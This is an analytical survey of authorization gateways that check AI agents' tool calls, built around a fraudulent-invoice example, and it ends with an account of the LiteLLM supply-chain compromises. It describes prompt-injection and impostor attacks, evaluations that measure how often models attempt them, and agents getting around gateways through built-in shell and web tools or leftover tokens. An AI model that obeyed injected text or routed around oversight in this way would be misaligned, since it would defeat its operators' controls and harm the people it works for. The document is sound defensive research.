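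The first accepted message binds the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Every accepted message gets an identifier, which expires after a while. The runtime must include the latest identifier in each tool call. The gateway then looks up the user in its own records and applies three sets of rules:

1. The user's role must permit the tool. The roles are owner, member, guest and system, and the gateway refuses any tool that the policy does not mention.
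2. The arguments must satisfy the rules for that tool, such as permitted file paths, web addresses and recipients, and a maximum size for anything the tool writes.
3. The tool must be within its rate limit. Refused calls do not count toward the limit, so an attacker cannot use up the allowance with bad requests.

A payee list fits into the second set, and the paper tested one on simulated banking tasks. The €25,000 cap fits less well because the rate limit counts calls, not amounts. A limit of five payments a day, at up to €5,000 each, would keep the agent within the cap, but it would also stop the agent after five €40 invoices.

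*aiAuthZ* keeps the rules and keys on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for it. When Ash, an agent in *Agents of Chaos*, obeyed an impostor, it deleted its own configuration files. If the authorization rules had been among those files, Ash would have deleted them too. An agent under *aiAuthZ* could still wreck its own machine if it had the tools, but the rules would survive.

By default, this gateway is only a policy decision point and leaves enforcement to the runtime, which is weak if an attacker controls the runtime. In an optional mode, once the gateway approves a call, it injects the credential and forwards the call itself.

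#### What the signature does and does not stop

The user binding would have stopped the researcher who took the name "Chris" from giving Ash orders as its owner, because the researcher could copy the owner's display name but not the owner's key. Writing "the owner has approved this" in a message has no effect, because the gateway identifies the user from the signature and ignores the text. The binding also stops replayed messages and prevents one user from taking over another's session.

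It would not stop the fraudulent invoice. Suppose a clerk signs the message "pay today's invoices". The agent opens the fraudster's email and calls create_payment with the new account number and the identifier of the clerk's message. The signature is real and the clerk is allowed to make payments, so the call passes every check up to the argument rules.

*aiAuthZ* describes the binding as decisive when the attacker is someone other than the active user. This wording can mislead, because the fraudster is also someone other than the clerk. The binding helps when a stranger has to message the agent directly, because the agent then acts with the stranger's permissions. It does not help when a verified user's request leads the agent to a stranger's text, which the paper leaves to the argument and rate rules.

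This design is awkward for agents that work unattended, because no user is there to sign messages. The system role lets an automatic scheduler sign "process new mail" every morning, but that signature proves only that the scheduler ran. A long job would also need new signed messages along the way because identifiers expire.

The shared key also lets the gateway compute a valid tag for any user. If a clerk denies having requested a payment, the log may therefore convince the company, but it should not convince an outside judge who distrusts the company. Public-key signatures would fix this, but checks would be slower and there would be more keys to manage.

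### *Bounded Agents*: rules about the whole session

The policy above considers earlier payments only through the daily total. Muruaga's gateway keeps a fuller history of each session and allows a request only if it meets six conditions:

- The caller has a verified place in the chain from the user to the agent and any sub-agents.
- The action is within the caller's scope, stays within its budgets, and does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
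- The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
- A high-impact action has a valid approval token.
- The gateway can reach the log.
- The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

A scope here has four parts: resources *R*, types of action *A*, classes of data *D*, and forbidden combinations *X*. When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope for the sub-agent's role:

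(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes permit, and it must obey every prohibition in either. The PDF reader therefore cannot pay anyone, because its role includes only reading. Whatever the parent has already used also counts against the sub-agent's budget. Token exchange permits this narrowing of scope but does not require it, whereas here the gateway computes it at every hand-off.

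The forbidden combinations are the more original part. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential mail and to write to outsiders, but not to do both in one session. Muruaga proves that forbidding such pairs works if every bad outcome requires some pair of actions, the forbidden list contains at least one such pair for each outcome, and the gateway decides requests one at a time. Once an agent has taken either action in a forbidden pair, the gateway has it on record and refuses the other. The proof is simple and looks right to the extent that the list is complete, which nobody can prove.

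For the invoice agent, this would protect the mail better than the money. The company could forbid reading mail and then sending it outside, but it would have to allow reading mail and then making a payment, because that is the agent's job. The design allows such exceptions by letting a purpose declared in advance lift the ban on a particular pair of actions. The gateway also classifies actions only by type and does not check individual parameters, which Muruaga leaves to other tools. It therefore could not distinguish a payment to the fraudster from a payment to Northgate, and the company would still need the payee list. The history also restarts with each session, so the gateway would not catch an agent that reads mail in one session and sends it outside in the next.

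### Tools, APIs and models

So far the gateway has stood between the agent and its MCP tools. A company can also place one in front of ordinary web APIs, or between the agent and its language model. This table follows the fraudulent €4,900 payment past each kind:

| Where the check is | What it can read | What it can stop | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | create_payment, the payee, the account and the amount | This payment | Why the model chose this account |
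| API or egress proxy, without decryption | The platform's hostname, network address and port | All connections to the platform | Whether the request is a payment |
| API or egress proxy, with decryption | Also the web method, the path and the body | This payment, if someone has written a rule for this API's format | Why the model chose this account |
| Model gateway | The clerk's instruction, the email, the proposed call and the cost of the model's work | The proposed call, before the runtime receives it | Whether the runtime made the payment |

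An egress proxy handles outgoing traffic of any kind, including a command-line request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. It therefore covers more traffic than a tool gateway but often extracts less detail from it. Google's gateway accepts all web traffic but extracts details such as the tool's name only for MCP. For a destination outside its registry, the conditions in Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* cover the host, the path and the web method. These conditions can let an agent read /v1/statements at a bank and refuse it everything else, but they can't set a limit of €5,000 or distinguish two operations that share an address and a method.

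To check the amount of a payment, something has to read the request body. agentgateway can send the body to an outside authorization service, up to 8,192 bytes by default, which is plenty for a payment. The proxy must first decrypt the traffic, so the company normally installs its own certificate on the agent's machine to make the agent's software accept the proxy in place of the real site. Without decryption, the proxy can only restrict where the agent connects. The latest version of agentgateway added rules for this that match the destination's address, port and hostname.

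A model gateway receives the conversation the agent sends to the model, and then the model's answer. Of these positions, it is the only one where a check can routinely compare the proposed payment with the clerk's instruction and the email. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* is a simple check at this position that allows or refuses proposed calls by the tool's name.

Google Cloud lets administrators write rules in plain English, such as one that bars automatic refunds of more than $75. When the model proposes a tool call, the gateway intercepts the response and sends the call, the rules and the chat history to a policy engine, where another language model decides whether the call follows the rules. If it doesn't, the engine replaces the call with a denial message. By default, the engine also checks whether the call matches what the user originally wanted. For example, an agent asked to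 summarise a calendar should not send email.

This catches some attacks that a fixed rule would miss, but the fraudulent invoice would be a hard case. The clerk's instruction was to pay invoices, and a payment to Northgate Paper looks like an invoice payment. The vaguer the instruction, the more actions match it. The judging model also reads the chat history, which includes the fraudster's email, and David C's description of language models as "inherently confusable" applies to it too. A numerical limit is better set in a fixed rule, because the wording of an email can't change how the rule is applied. Google presents the feature as an addition to ordinary access rules and rate limits.

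Model gateways also control spending on the model itself. agentgateway's *Budget and spend limits* describes caps for each API key in dollars or in tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Such a cap stops an agent stuck in a loop from running up a large bill. It does not limit what the agent does with its tools, since the model usage needed to propose a €4,900 payment might cost a few cents.

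The runtime may fail to execute a call the model proposes, execute it twice, or change its arguments first. The model gateway normally receives the tool's result with the next request to the model, but only as the runtime reports it. If the model proposes running a script that makes ten payments, the model gateway may have only one proposed call to check.

### Putting the policy into the two products

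The invoice policy would need several parts of each product. The placement below is an inference from their documentation:

| Part of the policy | Google's Agent Gateway | agentgateway |
|---|---|---|
| Only the invoice agent may call create_payment | Access rule on the agent's identity and the tool's name | Authorization rule on the token's claims and the tool's name |
| The account must match the payee | Outside service that reads the body | Rule or outside service that reads the arguments |
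| No payment above €5,000 | The same service, or a plain-language rule | Rule or outside service that reads the arguments |
| No more than €25,000 a day without approval | Outside service that keeps the total | Outside service that keeps the total |

Google's access rules can use a tool's name and some labels, such as whether the tool only reads data or might destroy it, but not the arguments of a call. The labels are only hints about the tool in general, so the rules cannot distinguish a payment of €18 from one of €4,900. To check the amount, the company would run its own authorization service and add a custom policy that makes the gateway send each request to it. An outgoing gateway accepts at most four custom policies, and Google does not guarantee the order in which policies of the same type run.

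Google's gateway governs agents on two of Google's own platforms, so the invoice agent would have to move off its Amazon server to use it. The gateway applies the registry and access rules only to calls that an agent sends out. For requests coming in from users, it can only scan the content.

agentgateway runs wherever the company installs it. Its basic rules, which agentgateway's *MCP authorization* describes, can combine the user with the tool's name but cannot use the arguments. Two other features can. One is a rule attached to the network route, and the other is a "guardrail", which can refuse a call, rewrite its arguments or edit its result. A guardrail can hand the decision to an outside server, which receives the method, the tool and the arguments in a structured form and doesn't have to parse the web request itself. If that server is down, agentgateway fails closed unless the administrator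 chooses otherwise. Envoy AI Gateway, another open-source product, lets its ordinary authorization rules use call arguments directly.

The daily cap is the hardest part to buy ready-made. A rule that examines one request at a time cannot keep a running total, so with either product the company would probably have to write a service that records what the agent has already paid. That service would have to be running and correct whenever the agent pays an invoice.

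## How well do per-request checks work in tests?

Published tests mostly confirm that gateways work as designed and refuse what their policies forbid. A company also needs to know how often its agent would misbehave without the gateway and how much ordinary work the policy blocks.

### What models refuse by themselves

*aiAuthZ* first tested models without a gateway. It adapted eight attack scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, gave 15 models access to dangerous tools, and ran each scenario five times at different levels of randomness. A model counted as attempting the attack if it wrote the dangerous tool call even once. This scoring is strict because a model that refuses four times out of five gets the same mark as one that never refuses.

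Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model per scenario, refused half. Qwen3 Max refused one of four, but its provider's rate limits cut the test short. Overall, the models attempted 44 of the 116 attacks they faced. A content-safety classifier flagged only four of the eight scenarios, because the requests sound ordinary and the problem is who is making them.

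In a second experiment, the models read an otherwise harmless log with an instruction to send data to an outsider hidden in the middle. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens long, but attempted the transfer at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. Two of the other four models attempted it at every length, and GPT-5 mini never did. So a refusal rate measured on short prompts may overstate how often an agent would refuse when reading a long mailbox.

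### Attacks that the policy forbids

With the gateway in place, none of the 44 attempts succeeded, nor did any of the 12 in the long-log experiment. The result for the 44 was expected, as *aiAuthZ* acknowledges, because the test identified the caller as someone other than the owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner. The useful finding is that the outcome was the same for all 15 models, so a company could change models without weakening that rule. But the eight scenarios included no legitimate requests, so a gateway that refused everything would have scored just as well.

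*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on agents that operate a web browser. A rule about clicks is nearly useless for these agents because a click on the same spot might open an email or delete it. CELLMATE is a browser extension that checks the web requests the clicks produce. A website's developers publish a list that maps requests to actions, such as "PlaceOrder", along with a menu of policies. A language model selects the policies that the user's task needs, and the user confirms them.

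The existing benchmark for attacks on browser agents, WASP, was too weak to test this properly. When the researchers reran it, its injected instructions succeeded less than 17% of the time against every model they tried. They therefore assumed that the attacker already had full control of the agent, and wrote 12 scripts to carry out attacks on GitLab, a site for managing code, such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and registering the attacker's own keys. CELLMATE blocked all 12 when its policies allowed the agent only to read and write GitLab issues.

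This is a better test of the check because the result does not depend on whether a model resisted. But all 12 goals needed actions the policy forbade. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit scenarios, where posting is a legitimate action and the attacker mostly wants the agent to post phishing or harassment. They state that CELLMATE cannot prevent the misuse of permitted actions.

### The Open Agent Passport and its bounty

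The largest test with human attackers comes from Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*. The Open Agent Passport is a signed document that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. A simplified one for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
{ "agent_id": "invoice-agent",
  "status": "active",
  "capabilities": ["payments.charge"],
  "limits": { "max_per_tx": 5000,
              "allowed_recipients": ["Northgate Paper",
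                                     "Harbour Cleaning"] } }
```

Before each tool call, the agent's framework pauses and sends the call to a policy engine, which works through these steps:

1. Refuse if the passport is not active.
2. Refuse if the passport does not list the capability.
3. Find the rules for that capability, and refuse if there are none.
4. Refuse if nobody has verified the agent's identity thoroughly enough for those rules.
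5. Compare the call's arguments with the limits, and refuse if the call breaks a rule.
6. Otherwise allow the call.

The engine signs a record of every decision. Because the pause happens inside the agent's framework, the design assumes an attacker does not control the framework. Version 1.0 checks each call separately, so it would not stop a series of €4,999 payments. Uchibeke plans to add running totals in version 1.1. The specification includes asking a person as a possible decision, but the reference software does not implement it yet.

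Uchibeke's company, APort, runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The contest has five tiers, and nobody had claimed the $5,000 prize for the hardest by March 2026. By then it had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorization decisions. Uchibeke compares the easiest tier with the hardest:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any merchant, high limits | No capabilities, $0 limit |
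| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

(Seven of the Tier 1 successes came before APort had fully connected the policy engine, which is why there are more successes than decisions.)

In Tier 1 the engine allowed 581 of the 586 requests it received, so the model was practically the only defence. The model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter. The 74.6% is therefore a good measure of how often people could persuade this model, and it is evidence against leaving the decision to the model.

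The zero in Tier 5 is harder to interpret. Uchibeke describes the policy as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", but writes elsewhere that it permits transfers to listed recipients within set amounts. If the first description is right, even an honest customer could not have made a transfer, and the bank could have achieved the same result by removing the transfer tool. The test would still show that nobody tricked the engine into allowing a forbidden call, even though contestants' attempts produced 150 malformed requests. It would not show how well a policy works when it has to allow some transfers.

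Zero successes also do not prove that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 879 attempts is (1 − *p*)^879. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.34%

So with 95% confidence, the success rate is below about 0.34%, or one attempt in 290.

But the attempts were not independent. Tiers 1 and 5 alone had 1,667 attempts in at most 1,151 sessions, so some sessions included more than one. Suppose, for illustration, that the 879 attempts came from 100 people and that each person's attempts tended to fail for the same reason. There would then be closer to 100 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 3%. A determined attacker also learns from each failure and can reuse whatever works, so one success would probably lead to many more.

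The two tiers also had different attackers, because participants chose which tier to attempt. Uchibeke reports that Tier 5 attracted participants who were more persistent. That should have made Tier 5 easier to break, so it probably does not explain the tier's zero success rate. The bigger problem is that the two tiers' policies are at opposite extremes. Subtracting these two tiers from the totals leaves 1,940 decisions for the three tiers in between, of which the engine refused 503. Those three tiers are the most like a working bank, but the paper does not give their success rates. Uchibeke plans to publish the full results in a companion paper.

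### Knowing which user is asking

*aiAuthZ* tested whether a gateway needs to verify the user behind each message as well as check the tool's arguments. It compared three designs on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*. The full gateway blocked all nine. A version with argument rules but no verified user, modelled on the Open Agent Passport, blocked four. A version with delegation tokens but no argument rules, modelled on the Agent Identity Protocol, blocked none.

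In the five cases where the first two designs produced different results, the attacker impersonated someone and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, such as the command line. A policy that doesn't account for who is asking has to either allow the tool or forbid it for everyone.

That argument is convincing, but the scores do not show which product is better. *aiAuthZ* rebuilt the policy logic of the other two designs instead of running their software, and it notes that a delegation protocol is meant to work alongside a policy engine. The nine cases also come from the collection of incidents that motivated *aiAuthZ*'s own design. Current models already refused most of these attacks, making the dangerous call in only six of the 42 combinations when *aiAuthZ* ran the seven authorization cases on six models.

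### Attacks stopped and work lost

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has agents perform ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments while an attacker plants instructions in the data that their tools return. It scores usefulness by whether the agent finishes the user's task and security by whether the attacker achieves their goal.

*aiAuthZ* used AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 combinations of task and attack for each condition. The gateway's main rule was a list of known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls the two models made toward the attacker's goals, including two password changes. But no attack succeeded without the gateway either. The seven calls may not have been enough to complete an attack under AgentDojo's scoring, or the models may have behaved differently between runs.

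The gateway refused one legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered the completion rate for tasks without an attack from 100% to 80%. That drop implies that there were only five such tasks. *aiAuthZ* concedes that a gateway does more harm than good on these tasks when the model already resists every attack. It also notes that any fixed policy with the same payee list would have blocked the same calls, with or without signed messages from the user.

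*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger AgentDojo test. Its system, PCAS, records which messages and tool results each action depended on, and applies rules to that record. For example, it can refuse to email an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret one. The test covers all four environments, with 4,745 attacked runs for each setup, and uses an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It appears in a later version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE.

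The researchers compared two policies. The first, from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The second checks where each argument came from, so even after reading a stranger's email, the agent can still pay an account that the user named. In the runs below, the software also repeated the user's request to GPT-4o after each batch of tool results.

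| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no defence | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5, *aiAuthZ* | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no defence | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, *aiAuthZ* | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
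| GPT-4o, argument policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Both GPT-4o policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but the FIDES policy also stopped more than half of the legitimate work. It would presumably block every payment by the invoice agent, since the agent can't pay an invoice without reading it. The argument policy is similar to a payee list.

Even the 0.9% is an overestimate. Of the 43 attacks counted as successful, 33 were Slack attacks, which AgentDojo counts as soon as the agent attempts them, although FORGE had refused every harmful call. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involved no tool call for FORGE to check.

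This test also gives the clearest measurement of false refusals. Each setup included 485 runs without an attack. The argument policy refused at least one call in 151 of them (31%), and the agent finished the task in only 36 of those. The FIDES policy refused at least one call in 287 runs, and the agent finished the task in 10 of those. Some of the refused calls may have been the agent's own mistakes, but none was caused by an attack.

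### Why customer-service agents did better with a check

A refusal can also help an agent finish its task correctly. Palumbo and colleagues tested PCAS on customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, in which an agent must follow an airline's or a shop's rules. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight booked by accident and keeps rephrasing the reason. The airline's policy does not cover accidental bookings, so PCAS blocks the cancellation and returns the reason to the agent, which can then offer something the policy allows.

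The paper's main result is that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across three leading models. These figures appear to be the share of runs that passed, since the runs with PCAS had no policy violations. The comparison used six tasks, each designed to elicit a particular violation, with 90 runs per condition.

The later version ran all 164 airline and retail tasks. Success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The experiments also differed in their prompts, since PCAS originally replaced the written policy in the agent's prompt, while FORGE's agents kept it. But the choice of the six tasks probably accounts for much of the difference between the earlier 45-point gain and the later gains of about seven points and one point. The smaller figures are a better guide for a company whose customers mostly make ordinary requests.

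### Mistakes in the policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that systems of this kind give strong guarantees only if their policies are correct, and that organisations often write their policies in ordinary language. It gives "do not share sensitive data" as an example of a rule whose meaning depends on context in a way that formal policy languages cannot express.

Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's written policy into formal rules ten times. They revised each translation until it agreed with a second judge, based on the same model, on every decision in a set of recorded runs. They then tested the translations on three new tasks. Three of the ten matched the hand-written rules, which passed every run, but the worst passed only 53% of runs.

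In the final set of five translations, seven of the eight failures were refused cancellations in one task. The translated rules required a valid reason or a new confirmation before any cancellation, but the airline requires a particular reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The recorded runs had included only cancellations that should have been refused, so the translation and the judge had agreed perfectly despite the error. A company could make the same mistake by testing its payment policy only on fraudulent invoices.

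CELLMATE gives the model an easier job, choosing from ready-made policies. Three leading models picked exactly the right set in at least 94% of tasks. They did worse on shopping tasks where they also had to fill in numbers, such as a spending limit, getting everything right between 81% and 97% of the time. Some errors gave the agent too little access to finish its task, while others gave it permissions it did not need. The user is supposed to notice both kinds in the confirmation window.

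### What the latency figures measure

*aiAuthZ* reports that its gateway adds at most 0.03 milliseconds (ms) per decision and compares this with the Open Agent Passport's 53 ms. It would be easy to conclude that one is nearly 2,000 times faster than the other, but the clocks covered different work:

| System | What the clock covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | A local policy decision | 0.006 to 0.030 ms |
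| Open Agent Passport, cloud | Finding the passport, applying the rules, signing the decision and handling the web request | 53 ms (median) |
| Open Agent Passport, local | The check in a separate Python process | 174 ms (median) |
| FORGE | A decision in the customer-service tests | Under 1 ms (median) |
| CELLMATE | Eleven page navigations | 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 to 16.02 with it |

According to Uchibeke, the rules account for about 15 of the 53 ms, finding the passport for about 20, signing for about 10, and the web request for about 8. *aiAuthZ* says its 0.03 ms includes two encrypted database writes, but writes that reach a disk normally take far longer, so the timer probably covered little more than the rules. The 53 ms leaves out the network trip between the agent and the server, which a company with a gateway on another machine would have to add to either number.

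For the invoice agent none of this matters much. At 40 invoices a day, a 53 ms check adds about two seconds a day.

Refusals usually delay agents more than the checks themselves do. Palumbo and colleagues tested PCAS on a group of agents that research drug side effects and need a supervisor's approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. With PCAS, the agents made no unauthorized queries in 15 runs, compared with 42 without it, and answered all 15 questions correctly instead of 14. But the average run took 102.5 seconds instead of 65.8, because the agents kept trying the query first, receiving a refusal, asking for approval and trying again. The researchers deliberately added to the delay by having the supervisor turn down the first request for approval.

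### Adaptive attackers and outside testers

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to get past it. Palumbo and colleagues cite an evaluation in which adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences, with success rates above 90%. They use it to argue against defences meant to detect injected text or train the model to ignore it. An attacker facing a fixed rule on tool calls instead has to look for a harmful action that the rule allows.

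The later version of their paper describes two such gaps. In the first, a user asks an agent to delete the largest file. FORGE can check the agent's choice against the list of files, but if the agent deletes that file and reads the list again, the rule would also permit it to delete the next largest. The researchers added a second rule to prevent this. The other gap remained in the test, where an attacker told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the user's dates. FORGE allowed this in three runs because the policy did not check the user's price limit.

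In both cases, the system's own developers found the gap. Most of the evidence here also comes from developers, since those behind all four systems designed and ran their own tests, and Uchibeke founded the company that operates the Open Agent Passport's software. The closest thing to an outside evaluation is one developer rebuilding another's policy for comparison, as *aiAuthZ* did with the Passport and Palumbo and colleagues did with FIDES. A developer has little reason to overstate how well a rival's design works, but also has little reason to tune it well.

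A strength of APort's contest is that it used outside attackers, but they could not read the policy, and Uchibeke notes that they tended to use persuasion rather than technical attacks on the protocol. A more informative contest would publish the policy in advance, let the agent make real transfers to approved recipients, and count how many honest customers were turned away as well as how many attackers.

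## When does a gateway miss traffic or fail?

Nearly all of those tests assumed that every call reached the check and that the check was working, but neither is certain in a real company. A gateway limits an agent only if all the traffic that matters passes through it, it interprets each request as the receiving service does, and it stays trustworthy and available. Anderson's reference monitor also had to be tamper-proof and always invoked. Interpretation is more of a problem for a gateway, because the gateway and the payment API are separate programs that each parse the request.

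### Tools outside the gateway

A tool gateway receives only the calls that the runtime sends to it. Many runtimes also have built-in tools that run on the agent's machine, such as a shell, a file editor and a web page fetcher. A shell command can contact a service directly, as the agent at PocketOS did. A browser tool can act through any account the browser is signed in to. Some model providers run web searches or code on their own servers, and those calls may never cross the company's network.

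*aiAuthZ* reports this problem in end-to-end tests with two agent runtimes. When the built-in shell, file and web tools stayed enabled alongside the gateway, the model used them for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The gateway's log would look normal afterwards because it would have no entry for the action.

An agent can bypass the gateway even without an attacker. When two tools do the same job, the model may have no reason to choose the supervised one. Suppose the company sets up a gateway with a payee list but leaves the old payment token in the runtime's environment. The invoice agent could then pay a bill from the command line, subject only to the payment API's own limits.

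### Closing the other routes

*aiAuthZ* offers three remedies and ranks them by strength.

The weakest safeguard is a configuration check. A command-line program scans the settings files of common runtimes and reports an error if the gateway is registered alongside built-in tools that overlap with it. In a test with OpenClaw, the checker passed a locked-down configuration and rejected one that left the overlapping tools enabled. But it does not monitor what the agent does, it can miss a runtime whose settings it doesn't understand, and somebody can change the settings after it runs. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends running it automatically with every software change instead of once at setup.

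A stronger remedy is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host machine's files. The agent can still have a shell, but any command that contacts Railway or a bank has to go through the gateway. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) draws the same lesson from older products that supervise employees' use of cloud services, where blocking direct connections works better than trusting software to choose the supervised route. The agent can still misuse anything else inside its network, and it may be able to send data out through a destination that the gateway has to permit. Hartman adds that some environments, such as shared development machines, cannot enforce such a network. This matters because coding agents often run on developers' machines.

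According to *aiAuthZ*, the strongest remedy is to keep the credentials only at the gateway, using the credential injection described earlier. A tool that bypasses the gateway then has no token to present. This works only if no other copy exists. Hartman lists environment variables, configuration files and the memory of other programs on the same machine as places where an agent might find one.

| What the agent does outside the gateway | Configuration check | Network with one exit | Credentials only at the gateway |
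|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the payment API with a built-in web tool | Warns about the tool | Forces the call through the gateway | The API refuses the call, which has no token |
| Uses a forgotten token from a file | Warns about the shell or web tool | Forces the call through the gateway | Does not help |
| Sends the company's mail to a public website | Warns about the web tool | Stops it, unless the gateway permits that site | Does not help |
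| Deletes files on its own machine | Warns about the shell | Protects only files stored elsewhere | Does not help |

The ranking is right for payments, which need a token, but doubtful for data theft. Anyone can send text to a public website without a credential, so the network restriction is the stronger control against that threat. A company whose agent reads mail and makes payments would want both controls.

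A company can also look for traffic that bypassed the gateway. Hartman suggests comparing the receiving service's log with the gateway's. If the payment API recorded 41 payments on Tuesday and the gateway forwarded 40, at least one payment bypassed the gateway. Hartman also suggests planting decoy credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm. Both methods detect a bypass only after the agent has tried it, and comparing logs works only if the service gives its customers a usable one.

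### When the gateway and the service read a request differently

Suppose the payment API accepts amounts as text and follows German notation, in which "4.900" means four thousand nine hundred. The gateway follows English notation and reads the same text as €4.90. It checks the payee, adds €4.90 to the daily total and forwards the request, and the API pays €4,900. After ten such payments, the gateway has counted €49 and the company has paid €49,000. The policy was correct and the gateway applied it to every request, but the gateway and the API read the amounts differently.

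An attacker can deliberately look for operations that the gateway and the receiving service treat differently. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes several flaws, disclosed and fixed in 2026, that could cause such mismatches in agentgateway.

The gateway and the payment API can also come to interpret the same request differently, even if neither has a bug. If the API's engineers add an optional field for a second payee, a gateway that hasn't been updated to handle the field will check only the first payee and forward the request with both.

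One defence is for the gateway to build a new request from the values it has checked, instead of forwarding the original. Unknown fields then never reach the API, and the amount arrives in a fixed format, such as a whole number of cents. The gateway should also refuse anything it cannot parse completely. This strictness will cause some false refusals, especially after an API update, and someone has to keep the gateway consistent with the API. It is also worth keeping the API's own €5,000 limit after installing a gateway, because the API applies that limit to the amount it is about to pay.

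### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

Attackers can also target the gateway itself. LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a company's programs use models from many providers through one interface. Companies run it as a gateway, and developers also install it as a Python package. A LiteLLM gateway normally holds an API key for each provider, and Hartman calls it one of the densest collections of credentials in any infrastructure.

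In March 2026 the attackers started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its build process. The compromised scanner exposed an API token, and malicious releases then appeared on PyPI, the public index from which most developers install Python packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attacker apparently bypassed the project's release process and uploaded two versions directly to PyPI on 24 March. PyPI had no reason to refuse the uploads if they came with a valid token. Both versions contained a program that searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

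LiteLLM says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is easier to believe. According to PyPI, LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads even if every install fetched a malicious version. PyPI's count is also much higher than the 47,000 that *aiAuthZ* cites from a secondary source. The number of victims is probably far smaller than 119,000, because automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly.

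Hartman's draft gives much larger figures for the whole campaign: more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities. Neither figure appears in LiteLLM's report or PyPI's. The 500,000 may come from early press coverage. In a BleepingComputer article reposted by Fixed Intel, sources counted about 500,000 data thefts, rather than corporate identities, and said many were duplicates. BleepingComputer could not confirm the number.

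Later analyses are more specific. CyberInsider's *LiteLLM breach data shows supply chain attack impacted 2,488 firms* reports that the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) reports more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 potentially exposed build pipelines. The pipeline count is very close to the number of files in the archive, so both companies may well have analysed the same material. CloudSEK warns that its figures describe possible exposure and do not show that malicious code ran in every pipeline. The campaign also compromised other tools, so these numbers cannot be attributed entirely to LiteLLM.

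It seems fair to say that the campaign exposed credentials at something like 2,500 organisations. The larger figures in Hartman's draft need better evidence.

The March attack is weaker evidence about gateways than Hartman makes it sound. LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway, was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. The people at risk had installed the Python package without specifying a version, or had installed other software that included it. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs took the latest version. Many of those machines may have used LiteLLM only as a library, not as a gateway. But on any machine that ran the malicious version as a gateway, the program would have had access to the providers' keys.

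### The October compromise

Seven months later, on 21 October, attackers published a malicious version 1.107.0, and this attack did reach the gateways. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the official Docker images were infected this time, and that the malware also took providers' keys from the gateway's database. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

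The attack began with credentials that LiteLLM had given to its own agents. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company had an experimental platform whose agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. To do this, the platform held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository. On 27 May someone accidentally published the platform's master key. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. It still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the platform and copy the GitHub token.

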